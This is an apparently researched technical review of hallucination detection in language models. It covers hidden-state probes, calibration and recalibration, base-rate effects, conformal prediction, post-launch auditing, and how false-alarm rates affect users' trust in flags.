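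The highest scores in this literature come from an easier test. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared detectors on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight so that they fit on a home graphics card. Instead of writing their own answers, the models read a true and a false answer to each question, both supplied by a benchmark. Linear probes reached AUCs of 0.904 to 1.000, and no method based on repeated sampling got above 0.541. It is encouraging that the signal survives compression, but the comparison favored the probes. As Aiersilan acknowledges, the sampling methods drew new answers from the question alone, so they could not distinguish the two supplied answers and could only score about 0.5.

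The perfect score is also suspect. It comes from simple statements such as "The capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence with Berlin. The test used 200 true statements drawn from only 78 facts. Unless the wording varied a great deal, identical statements probably appeared in both the training and the test data.

### What the probe detects

A probe that separates wrong from correct statements may be detecting the model's lack of knowledge about the subject, or text features that often accompany errors, such as an exact date attached to an obscure name, rather than falsehood itself. Either signal would produce a good AUC on a test set that resembles the training set, but would fail for users whose questions differ from that data.

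The best evidence that hidden states reflect something like falsehood comes from tests that supply the model with a true and a false answer to the same question. Because the question is the same, its difficulty can't explain how a probe tells the answers apart. Length explains little, since Lee and colleagues got AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 from length alone, against 0.95 for their probes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Aiersilan's probes still reached 0.90 to 0.93. These results show that a model's hidden states often differ between an answer that fits what it has learned and one that doesn't. If the model has learned a misconception, a probe should therefore favour the false answer.

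Other results point to missing knowledge. Mrykhin and Malykh also applied their probes at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. In eight of nine combinations, these probes did better than linear probes given the whole answer. The hidden state at that point may already contain the answer to a trivia question, but it can hardly contain the result of a many-step mathematics problem. For such problems, the probe is more likely to be detecting whether the question is of a kind the model gets wrong.

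*FactCheckmate* (2024) concludes that question difficulty plays no part in the predictions of its classifier, which also flags hallucinations before they appear. The paper's evidence is that the classifier was right only about half the time when trained on Llama 2 7B's word embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before any layer has combined them. But this result doesn't rule out difficulty, because difficulty depends on how words combine, for instance on whether a first name and a surname belong to someone famous, and the model computes this only in later layers. A classifier could read difficulty from those layers and still fail on the embeddings.

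If probes had found a general mark of falsehood, it should also look the same across datasets. Lee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the correct answers from that of the wrong ones to get the direction in which the two groups differ. Removing this direction reduced detection to chance, but that result is almost guaranteed, since the two groups then have the same average in every direction that remains. The more informative finding is that the directions from different datasets were at right angles to each other, so a score along one would carry no information about a score along another.

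Probes mostly do poorly on data unlike their training data. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of their three question sets and tested them on the third, the probes got AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that probes trained on errors people had edited into a text did poorly on errors models had made themselves. The main exception is Obeso and colleagues, whose probes carried over from facts to mathematics. They trained on thousands of varied prompts, which may have forced the probes to rely on patterns that aren't specific to one dataset.

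A probe on one model's hidden states can flag hallucinations in text that another model wrote, so its score need not reflect the writing model's own uncertainty. When Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read answers by the other four, the AUCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, and text by larger models was harder to judge. Mrykhin and Malykh likewise found that the largest model was usually the best detector, even for text by another model. These results fit the explanation that the model reading the text compares it with its own knowledge, since a small model knows too little to check a large model's text. Style could also explain some of the results, if models invent details in similar ways.

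Rathmayr and colleagues rely entirely on such a second reader, or observer model. It receives the retrieved documents, the question and the finished answer, and a probe on its hidden states predicts whether the documents support the answer. One probe per observer, fitted on 15,090 human-labelled answers, reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on text from six different models. Asking the same observers directly whether anything in the answer lacked support gave AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73. This comparison overstates what the hidden states add, because only the probe was fitted on labelled examples. This kind of probe has a narrower target than the others, so it should flag a true statement that the documents don't support and pass a false one that they do.

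### Real names, false links

Obeso and colleagues name relational errors, in which a model falsely links real entities, as the main limit of their approach, since there may be no invented entity to find. For example, a model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may write "Chicago". Both names are real and often appear together in the training text, but the link between them is false. The paper's labelling instructions reduce the problem by counting an entity as correct only if it is right in its sentence, so "Chicago" would be marked as wrong. When no single word was at fault, the labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The paper doesn't report how well the probes did on relational errors alone.

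Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested errors like the Chicago one in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 sentences to complete, built from facts in the database Wikidata, and it got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject of the sentence, such as "Barack Obama", and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called 1,406 errors associated because the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer, which meant the model had drawn heavily on the subject. The other 7,381 were unassociated. For example, the model might write that a little-known Brenda Johnston was born in "Portland" while hardly drawing on her name.

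They then trained probes to separate each group of errors from correct answers, and tested two simpler scores alongside them. The AUCs were:

| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
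| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Results for a Mistral model followed the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and carry little information about whether its output is true. The last row of the table supports this conclusion. A count of page views, which involves no model, came within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated errors, so measuring how famous the subject is could provide much of what a probe offers there.

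Even the AUC of 0.69 may overstate how well the probes detect errors. By definition, every associated error depends on its subject more than the average correct answer does. If half of the correct answers fall below that average, ranking all answers by this dependence would give an AUC of about 0.75 without any information about truth. Adding associated errors to the training data didn't solve the problem, and the AUC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

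The source of the mistakes can explain why this result differs from Aiersilan's 0.90 or better on TruthfulQA. In Aiersilan's test, the model read a misconception that someone else had chosen, and it may well have learned the correct answer. Cheang and colleagues collected errors that a model itself made when it always wrote its most likely token, which selects cases where its learned associations lead it to a wrong answer. A warning in a product has to flag the model's own errors, so their result is more relevant, although it covers only short completions.

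Associated errors were 16% of all errors in the experiment, but the share varied greatly with how well known the subject was. For the subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For those with the most, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that probes mostly miss. The share could be higher in a product whose users ask mainly about well-known subjects, and a larger model that has learned more obscure facts would make fewer unassociated errors for probes to catch. The newest models in any of these experiments, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, date from 2025 and are far weaker than those in today's leading products, so a builder would have to measure the mix of errors in a current model and the probe's recall on each kind.

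## Calibration, and what happens when the traffic changes

The second premise is that a score keeps its meaning on a product's own traffic. A good AUC can't establish this, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. That order can stay the same even when a score of 30% no longer means that about 30% of statements with that score are wrong.

### What calibration means

A score is calibrated if, for every value p it takes,

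P(wrong | score = p) = p

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a model's confidence in its answers to be calibrated. The condition depends on the distribution of the questions, so a score that is calibrated on trivia can be badly miscalibrated on tax law.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical licensing questions where it gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

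A detector can be well calibrated without ranking statements well, and the reverse is also true. If 20 of 100 statements are wrong, a product that puts "20%" beside every one of them is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every score of a calibrated detector leaves its AUC unchanged but makes every probability wrong. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the detector with the second-highest AUC, a modest 0.638, gave most statements scores between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of the statements in that range were hallucinated.

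The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software sorts statements into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with its share of wrong statements, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (statements in bin / all statements) · |share wrong − average score|

Here is a made-up example with 100 statements, 20 of them wrong:

| Bin | Statements | Average score | Wrong | Gap |
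|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 60 | 0.05 | 6 (10%) | 0.05 |
| Middle scores | 30 | 0.30 | 6 (20%) | 0.10 |
| High scores | 10 | 0.80 | 8 (80%) | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06.

A low ECE can hide large errors that cancel out across groups. Suppose a detector gives a 30% probability of error to 50 statements about tax and 50 about history, and 25 of the tax statements but only 5 of the history statements are wrong. The ECE is zero because 30% of all the statements are wrong, but the detector understates the 50% error rate on tax and overstates the 10% rate on history. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) shows hidden gaps of this kind in six subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, among answers given 90% to 100% confidence. Its remedy, multicalibration, requires the probabilities to be right within each group as well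 as overall, so it needs labelled examples from every group. The observer probes of Rathmayr and colleagues had an ECE of 0.07 to 0.09 over all tasks together but as high as 0.12 on a single task.

### Recalibration

A builder with some labelled statements can correct the probabilities without touching the detector. Both common methods start by converting the score s to log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)). Platt scaling then fits two numbers, a and b:

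new score = σ(a · z + b)

Temperature scaling fits only one, T:

new score = σ(z / T)

The arithmetic is the same as for the sampling temperature, but here the builder picks the T that gives the best match with the labels. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, so temperature scaling can make a detector's scores less extreme but can't correct scores that are all too high. Platt scaling can correct them by changing b. If a and T are positive, neither method changes the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same.

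*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared temperature scaling and Platt scaling on verbalised confidence, the score GPT-5-mini output when asked how confident it was, but both corrections work the same way on any score. On a set of edited headlines, with 1,000 labelled examples for fitting, the ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.136 with temperature scaling and to 0.031 with Platt scaling.

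The paper's Brier scores suggest that the second result is nearly worthless, although it looks excellent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always stating 0.5 gives exactly 0.25, and temperature scaling got 0.251, so it had probably flattened everything to about 0.5. In that case, the ECE of 0.136 implies that GPT-5-mini was right about 36% of the time. Putting 36% beside every answer would give a Brier score of 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, and Platt scaling did no better, at 0.235. Its recalibrated confidence was about right on average but contained almost no information about which answers were correct. Recalibration is useful only when the original score already tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

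### When the error rate changes

Even a perfectly calibrated probe loses its calibration when errors become rarer or more common. Suppose a builder fits a probe on data where 10% of statements are wrong, but in the product only 2% are wrong. If the probe gives a new statement in the product a score of 50%, what should the score be instead?

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of being wrong divided by the probability of being right. Bayes' rule says that

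odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often wrong statements get this score than correct ones do.

1. In the fitting data, the odds before seeing the score were 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9.
2. A score of 50% means odds of 1 afterwards, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (1/9) = 9.
3. In the product, the odds before seeing the score are 0.02 / 0.98 = 1/49.
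4. The odds afterwards are therefore 9 × 1/49 = 9/49, or about 0.18.
5. Converted back to a probability, that is 9 / (9 + 49) = 9/58, or about 16%.

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose 9% of wrong statements and 1% of correct ones get this score. Among 10,000 statements in the fitting data, 90 wrong and 90 correct statements get it, so half of the statements with this score are wrong. Among 10,000 in the product, 18 wrong and 98 correct statements get it, so only 16% (18 of 116) are wrong.

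In log-odds, the correction subtracts ln(49/9), about 1.7, from every score, so a builder who knows the new error rate only has to change b. The AUC stays the same, so a team that monitors only AUC would miss the problem.

The calculation assumes that only the error rate has changed, so that the share of wrong statements getting each score is the same in the product as in the fitting data, and likewise for correct statements. That is doubtful when the error rate fell because the model got better, since a better model no longer makes the easy mistakes and the probe may score the remaining ones differently.

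Data from Rathmayr and colleagues fit this suspicion. They tested a probe on answers from six models, and 34.9% of the answers were hallucinated. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.763. For two of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of answers were hallucinated, and F1 dropped to about 0.40. If precision and recall were both 0.763 overall, the lower hallucination rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.52. The rest of the drop probably comes from the probe ranking these two models' answers less accurately. Its AUC was 0.81 to 0.82 for them and 0.84 to 0.92 for the other four.

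### New subjects and longer inputs

Other changes in the traffic alter the hidden states, and adjusting b cannot be relied on to correct for that. Most experiments on such changes report only AUC, so they show whether the ranking holds up but not whether the probabilities stay calibrated.

Results on new subjects are mixed. Obeso and colleagues' probes, trained on facts, also worked on mathematics, but most others did badly on data unlike their training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on one benchmark, RAGTruth, and tested them on another, HaluEval. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering and 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue, which RAGTruth doesn't contain. On summaries it was only 0.64 to 0.70, although RAGTruth contains plenty of them. A builder therefore can't assume that a probe trained on one set of summaries will work on the summaries in a particular product.

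How the training text was produced can matter more than its subject. Lee and colleagues found a direction that separates correct from wrong answers in prepared pairs with an AUC of 0.943. On text the model had generated, the same direction had an AUC of 0.477, no better than chance. It was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates the model's own right and wrong answers.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, got a more encouraging result on an artificial task. The model is given eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens as interference, and must name the action paired with one of the nouns. A probe reads the answer from the hidden state, and the signal is whether that answer matches the word the model produces. They fitted the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the kind of distracting text or the amount of interference.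 Without refitting, the probe predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models under each change, by an average of 0.10 in AUC. With two changes at once, it still did better on five of the six.

This lead is only the difference between the two signals, so both could have got worse while it remained. The prompt also contains every fact needed for the task, and the answer is a single word, so the task is more like looking something up in a contract than recalling a date.

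Conversations in a product can be much longer than training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on short inputs to classify users' requests. On long inputs, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the cases it should have caught, and an attention-weighted version missed 88%. A design that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3%. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

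A hallucination flag for a single name or date doesn't average over the whole conversation, so conversation length should affect it less. But a score for a whole answer still has to be computed by either averaging the token scores or taking the highest one. Either way, a score of 0.4 can mean something different for a long answer than for a short one, so an audit has to check long and short answers separately.

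### What post-training does to probabilities

Post-training, the later stages of a model's training, turns a base model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Base models tend to be well calibrated, which Nakkiran and colleagues attribute to the training penalty. Suppose a base model gives one answer a 70% probability, counting all its wordings, on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability on all such questions would reduce the penalty. If this adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during training.

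The adjustment is easy only if the model's internal state contains information, before the first word, about how likely the model is to reach each answer. That is plausible for "Paris" but much less so for the result of a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, and that step-by-step reasoning can break this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled and grouped answers, much as semantic entropy does, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered briefly but not when they reasoned first, and instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style.

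Calibration loss from post-training has been a known problem since GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the finding that instruction tuning and training on human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

*The Alignment Paradox* measured how instruction tuning affects calibration by comparing five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264 after tuning. The number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 56 to 560 in that model and from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3 8B.

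Part of this rise may come from the measure. The paper measures confidence as the reciprocal of perplexity, which averages over tokens, so a stock phrase around the answer can raise confidence by adding many predictable tokens. When the instruction-tuned models completed bare prompts in the same format as the base models, the increase in confident errors shrank, but the instruction-tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many as the base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which measured confidence by asking the models for it, also found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models, whatever the chat format.

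The damage is at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored good calibration in Qwen3 4B, a model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, by training it further on example answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the finished model's confidence without retraining it. Customers of a closed model can do neither, but they can fit Platt scaling to its logprobs if the provider returns them.

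A probe fitted on the finished model avoids the problem, because its probabilities come from the probe's own weights and the labels it was trained on. Further training of the model can still make the probe unreliable.

### Model updates and rounding errors

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect things like personal information or harmful requests. Duan then froze the probes, changed the models in twelve ways and measured the probes' AUC again. None of the probes were trained to detect hallucinations, so the results only suggest how a hallucination probe might perform after such changes.

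Compressing the model's weights to fewer bits did the probes little harm. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, and no probe ended up below 0.70. Fine-tuning did much more harm, even with LoRA adapters. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one case in seven ended below 0.70. A fall of this size occurred in 57% of all cases for the personal-information probe, but in 8% for a probe that separates harmful requests from safe ones that resemble them.

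The new model's hidden states usually still held the information, but in a slightly different direction. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. When the frozen probe was applied to the mapped states, it recovered in all 111 cases that needed repair. The study counted a probe as recovered if it regained half the lost AUC or got back above 0.70. This method saves most of the labelling, but a team still needs some labels to check whether the repair worked.

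A replacement model may not even have hidden states of the same length. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid this problem by describing each input by the angles between its hidden state and those of a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles in any model, and entry 17 always refers to the same anchor. A probe trained on one model's angles can then run on another's.

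They report how much of a probe's AUC above 0.5, the chance level, remains after the probe is transferred to another model. Their mathematics test is the closest to a hallucination flag. After the first 128 tokens of a solution, a probe predicts whether the final answer will be right. Probes trained on the same model had an average AUC of 0.818, and transferred probes averaged 0.780, so the transferred probes kept 88% of the AUC above 0.5 (0.280 of 0.318). The average share kept was at least 85% in each of the other settings.

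An average like this can hide a complete failure. The mathematics probes had an AUC of about 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, although a probe trained on that model's own hidden states reached 0.79. A builder might see no sign of this failure in the transferred scores. The paper also reports only ranking, so even after a successful move, the builder would have to check the probabilities and the threshold again.

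Hidden states also change slightly even when the model stays the same. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers. Each addition is rounded, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. The number format also affects the rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models to recognise spam or to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes were trained under one setting and run under others.

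At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed between runs. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed, mostly because the text itself was different. With the common 16-bit format bf16, changing only the batch size produced a different twentieth token in a quarter of cases. About 0.15% of verdicts changed where the two runs' tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they differed. Verdicts changed equally often in each direction, so the AUC hardly moved.

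Most of this is harmless for a hallucination flag, since a different statement should get its own score. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a worse result when they accidentally fitted a probe in one number format and ran it in another, which lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.16. Their mismatch may have been bigger, or spam may be an easy enough task that a mismatch does little harm. Matching the formats takes little work, so a builder has little reason to find out which explanation is right.

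### What conformal prediction guarantees

A builder who distrusts the probabilities can ask for a guarantee that doesn't depend on them. Conformal prediction provides one. To limit false alarms to 10%, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 statements known to be correct, drawn from the product's traffic.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 90th score as the threshold, and flag any new statement that scores higher.

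Suppose a new correct statement comes from the same source as the 99. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. In general, with n correct statements and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest score.

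The guarantee holds for any detector, so it doesn't show that the detector is good. A detector that output random numbers would satisfy it but would catch only 10% of the wrong statements. The guarantee also covers only the average false alarm rate over all traffic, so the rate could be 30% on tax questions if it is lower on other subjects.

The one assumption is exchangeability, which means that the scores of the old and new statements, taken together, must be equally probable in any order. New subjects, longer conversations and model updates all break this assumption. Taking many statements from one conversation can also break it, because their errors tend to occur together. A team should therefore draw at most one statement from each conversation.

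*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests probes that predict when a robot is about to fail at a task, including on tasks missing from the calibration data. It compares two conformal methods with Learn-then-Test, a related procedure that tests whether the calibration data support a chosen error limit. None of the three methods' theoretical guarantees applied to the new tasks, but in practice the limits held in far more runs with Learn-then-Test. Learn-then-Test also sets no threshold when the data can't support the chosen limit. This is useful in a product too, since showing no flag may be better than showing one with a false guarantee. But no method can detect a change in traffic from old data alone.

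### Auditing a flag after launch

The only way to know whether a score still means what it did is to label some of the product's own statements and compare. A team could do it as follows:

1. Store the score of each statement together with the subject, the length of the conversation, the version of the model and the number format.
2. Draw a random sample that includes unflagged statements, with extra ones from the high scores, which are rare, and weight the results to make up for that.
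3. Have people label each statement as right or wrong without seeing its score.
4. Compare the average score with the share of wrong statements in each bin, for all the traffic and for each important subject.
5. Repeat the audit on a schedule, and straight after any change to the model's weights, as Duan recommends for fine-tuning.

When testing a change to server settings, the team should also count how many individual flags appear or disappear. In Khatri's experiment, 2.8% of verdicts changed at the twentieth token, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points because the new errors and new correct verdicts mostly cancelled out.

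Checking calibration takes many labels. With 200 labelled statements that score about 0.30, the measured share of wrong ones has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Checking four bins in ten subjects at that precision takes 8,000 labels. Low error rates are even harder to estimate precisely. If 10 of 500 random statements are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.6%. In the odds example, that range would put the corrected figure for a score of 50% between 9% and 25%.

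Who supplies the labels depends on the subject. A company that sells a tool for reading contracts can pay lawyers, and may already have them checking its output. A general chat product has no such group, and if its staff aren't allowed to read private conversations, it needs volunteers who agree to share theirs. Users' complaints are free but make a poor sample, since people report only the errors they notice and are more likely to notice flagged ones.

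Automatic labelling with web search is cheap, but it is unreliable when error rates are low. Suppose 2% of a product's statements were wrong. A labelling system with the 81% recall and 15.8% false positive rate of the one Obeso and colleagues built would report an error rate of 0.02 × 0.81 + 0.98 × 0.158, or about 17%, and about 90% of the statements it marked as wrong would be correct. People would have to check everything it marked, as well as a sample of what it passed.

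The format of the labelled examples matters as much as their number. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on answers in the same format as those the probes would check in use, and compared them with probes trained on at least six times as many question-and-answer pairs without documents. The probes trained on the smaller set scored 0.08 to 0.21 higher in AUC, even after the researchers removed the largest of the other differences between the two. A team is therefore probably better off with a few thousand labels from real traffic than with a large public dataset. It can use those labels for both refitting and auditing, provided it keeps the two sets separate.

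Between audits, a team can watch for warning signs that need no labels. A jump in the share of statements above the threshold means that the users, the model or the probe has changed. Bakker and Louizos also found that inputs lay farther from their nearest anchor in one of the cases where a probe transferred poorly, so distance from the training examples might be another warning sign.

The team can also use the audit to decide how much to repair. If every bin is off by about the same amount in log-odds, the error rate has probably changed and the team only needs to refit b. If high scores are too high and low scores too low, the team needs to refit a as well. If wrong statements no longer score higher than correct ones, refitting a and b won't help, and the team needs to realign the probe or retrain it on new data.

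## False alarms and how many users will tolerate

The third premise is that flags are right often enough to deserve attention. A detector that ranks statements well and stays calibrated on new traffic can still raise too many false alarms, because the share of flags that are right also depends on how often the model makes mistakes.

### Precision and the base rate

Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of all statements that are wrong. Let R be the detector's recall and F its false positive rate. Of all the statements a model writes, a share b · R is wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − b) · F is correct and flagged. Precision is the wrong share divided by the total:

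precision = b · R / (b · R + (1 − b) · F)

On long answers, the best probes of Obeso and colleagues had about 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate. If a detector with those rates checks an answer containing 50 names, dates and other entities, 5 of which the model made up, the user can expect 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 true flags and 45 × 0.1 = 4.5 false ones, so precision is 3.5 / 8, or 44%. If the model made up only 1, the user can expect 0.7 true flags and 4.9 false ones, and precision is 12.5%.

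| Fabricated entities out of 50 | True flags | False flags | Precision | Share wrong among unflagged entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 64% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 (one in every ten answers) | 0.07 | 4.99 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The detector is the same in every row. When the model improves from five fabrications per answer to one, the number of flags the user sees drops from eight to between five and six, and seven in every eight flags are now false. Even a flawless answer gets five flags on average. If false flags occur independently, only about one flawless answer in 200 has no flags.

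So upgrading the model behind a detector raises the share of flags that are false alarms, even if the detector works just as well on the new model. The real figures may also be lower than the table suggests, because a flag on a correct entity counted as a success if the labelling system had also wrongly marked it as hallucinated.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more fabrications. With 1 fabrication in 50 entities, half the flags are right only if recall is 49 times the false positive rate. Suppose the scores of correct and fabricated entities follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.90. (This assumption reproduces the 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate.) At the threshold where half the flags are right, roughly one answer in three would carry a flag, which seems tolerable, but the flags would catch only about 20% of the fabrications.

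### What a false flag costs

Whether 12.5% is too low depends on what the user stands to lose. Let p be the probability that a statement is wrong, B the benefit when a flag leads the user to catch an error, and C the cost of a false flag, mostly the time spent checking something that was fine. If the user checks every flag, flagging the statement brings p · B on average and costs (1 − p) · C. It's worth doing when

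p · B > (1 − p) · C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

It helps to measure B in wasted checks. If catching one error is worth n wasted checks, the threshold is 1 / (n + 1). These values are made up, but the differences in scale are realistic:

| Statement | Wasted checks that one caught error is worth | Flag if the probability of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Baking time in a recipe | 3 | 25% |
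| Case cited in a legal brief | 99 | 1% |
| Dose of a drug | 9,999 | 0.01% |

A flag is useful only if this threshold lies between the risk of an unflagged statement and the risk of a flagged one. Otherwise the user should do the same thing whether or not a statement is flagged.

For the recipe, the detector above works when the model gets 5 details in 50 wrong, because a flagged baking time then has a 44% chance of being wrong. With a better model, the chance is 12.5%, and the cook should ignore the flag. For the legal citation it's the other way round. With 5 errors in 50, even an unflagged citation has a 3.6% chance of being wrong, so the lawyer should check them all. With 1 in 50, the unflagged risk drops to 0.7%, and checking only the flagged citations starts to make sense. (Many lawyers would value a caught error at far more than 99 checks, since one invented case can bring sanctions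 from a court. They should still check everything.)

The unflagged risk for the drug dose is above 0.01% in every row of the first table, so telling users to check every dose serves them better than any flag from this detector.

A product that covers all three therefore needs at least three thresholds, and calibrated probabilities to apply them to. It also has to infer what the text is for, because the model's hidden states may not indicate whether a date will go into a pub quiz or a visa application.

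B and C are harder to estimate than they appear in the formula. B should count only the errors that the user would otherwise have missed. C should include any loss in the usefulness of later flags, since users may stop checking after several flagged statements turn out to be correct. Psychologists who study alarms have been trying for decades to measure this loss.

### Responding to an alarm and trusting its silence

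Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is acting as if all is well when there is no alarm. (Research on AI assistants uses "reliance" more broadly, for accepting or rejecting any output.) In principle, compliance should depend only on the precision of the alarms, and reliance only on how often the absence of an alarm is correct. The distinction grew out of Meyer's earlier experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people made poor use of a warning system whether or not its warnings were valid.

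Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two apart. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. The experiment proper had 80 trials of 30 seconds, and in half of them the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no help. For the other groups, a synthesised voice announced failures:

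- One group's aid made no mistakes.
- One group's aid announced all 40 failures, but also gave an alarm on 32 of the 40 trials without one. Its precision was 56%.
- One group's aid never gave a false alarm, but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The students knew in advance whether their aid made mistakes, and of which kind. When the false-alarm-prone aid correctly announced a failure, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds with no aid. The false alarms also made students worse at telling failures from normal trials than students with no aid. Missed failures did not harm compliance in this way, since students responded in 0.37 seconds when the miss-prone aid announced a failure.

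The false alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence, although the aid was always right when it stayed silent. Before any alarm sounded, they steered worse than the group with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to see the whole aid as faulty.

So an alarm that was right more than half the time was worse than no alarm. This seems a bad sign for a flag with 44% precision. But the result may not apply directly, because a student who distrusts an alarm can check the gauge in a second or two, and has a second task that suffers during the check. Other experiments had very different results.

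### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be, in general, to help people. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each from −2 to 2 according to whether people did significantly worse or better with the aid than without it, and fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

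In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on controllers' radar screens. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%.

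Both numbers refer to reliability, not precision. Reliability is the share of all cases in which the aid is right, including those in which it correctly flags nothing. The detector in the 50-entity example is 88% reliable with 5 fabrications and 90% reliable with 1, so it meets the 70% rule in both cases. But a detector that never flags anything would score 90% and 98%, so the rule is no use for judging flags when errors are rare.

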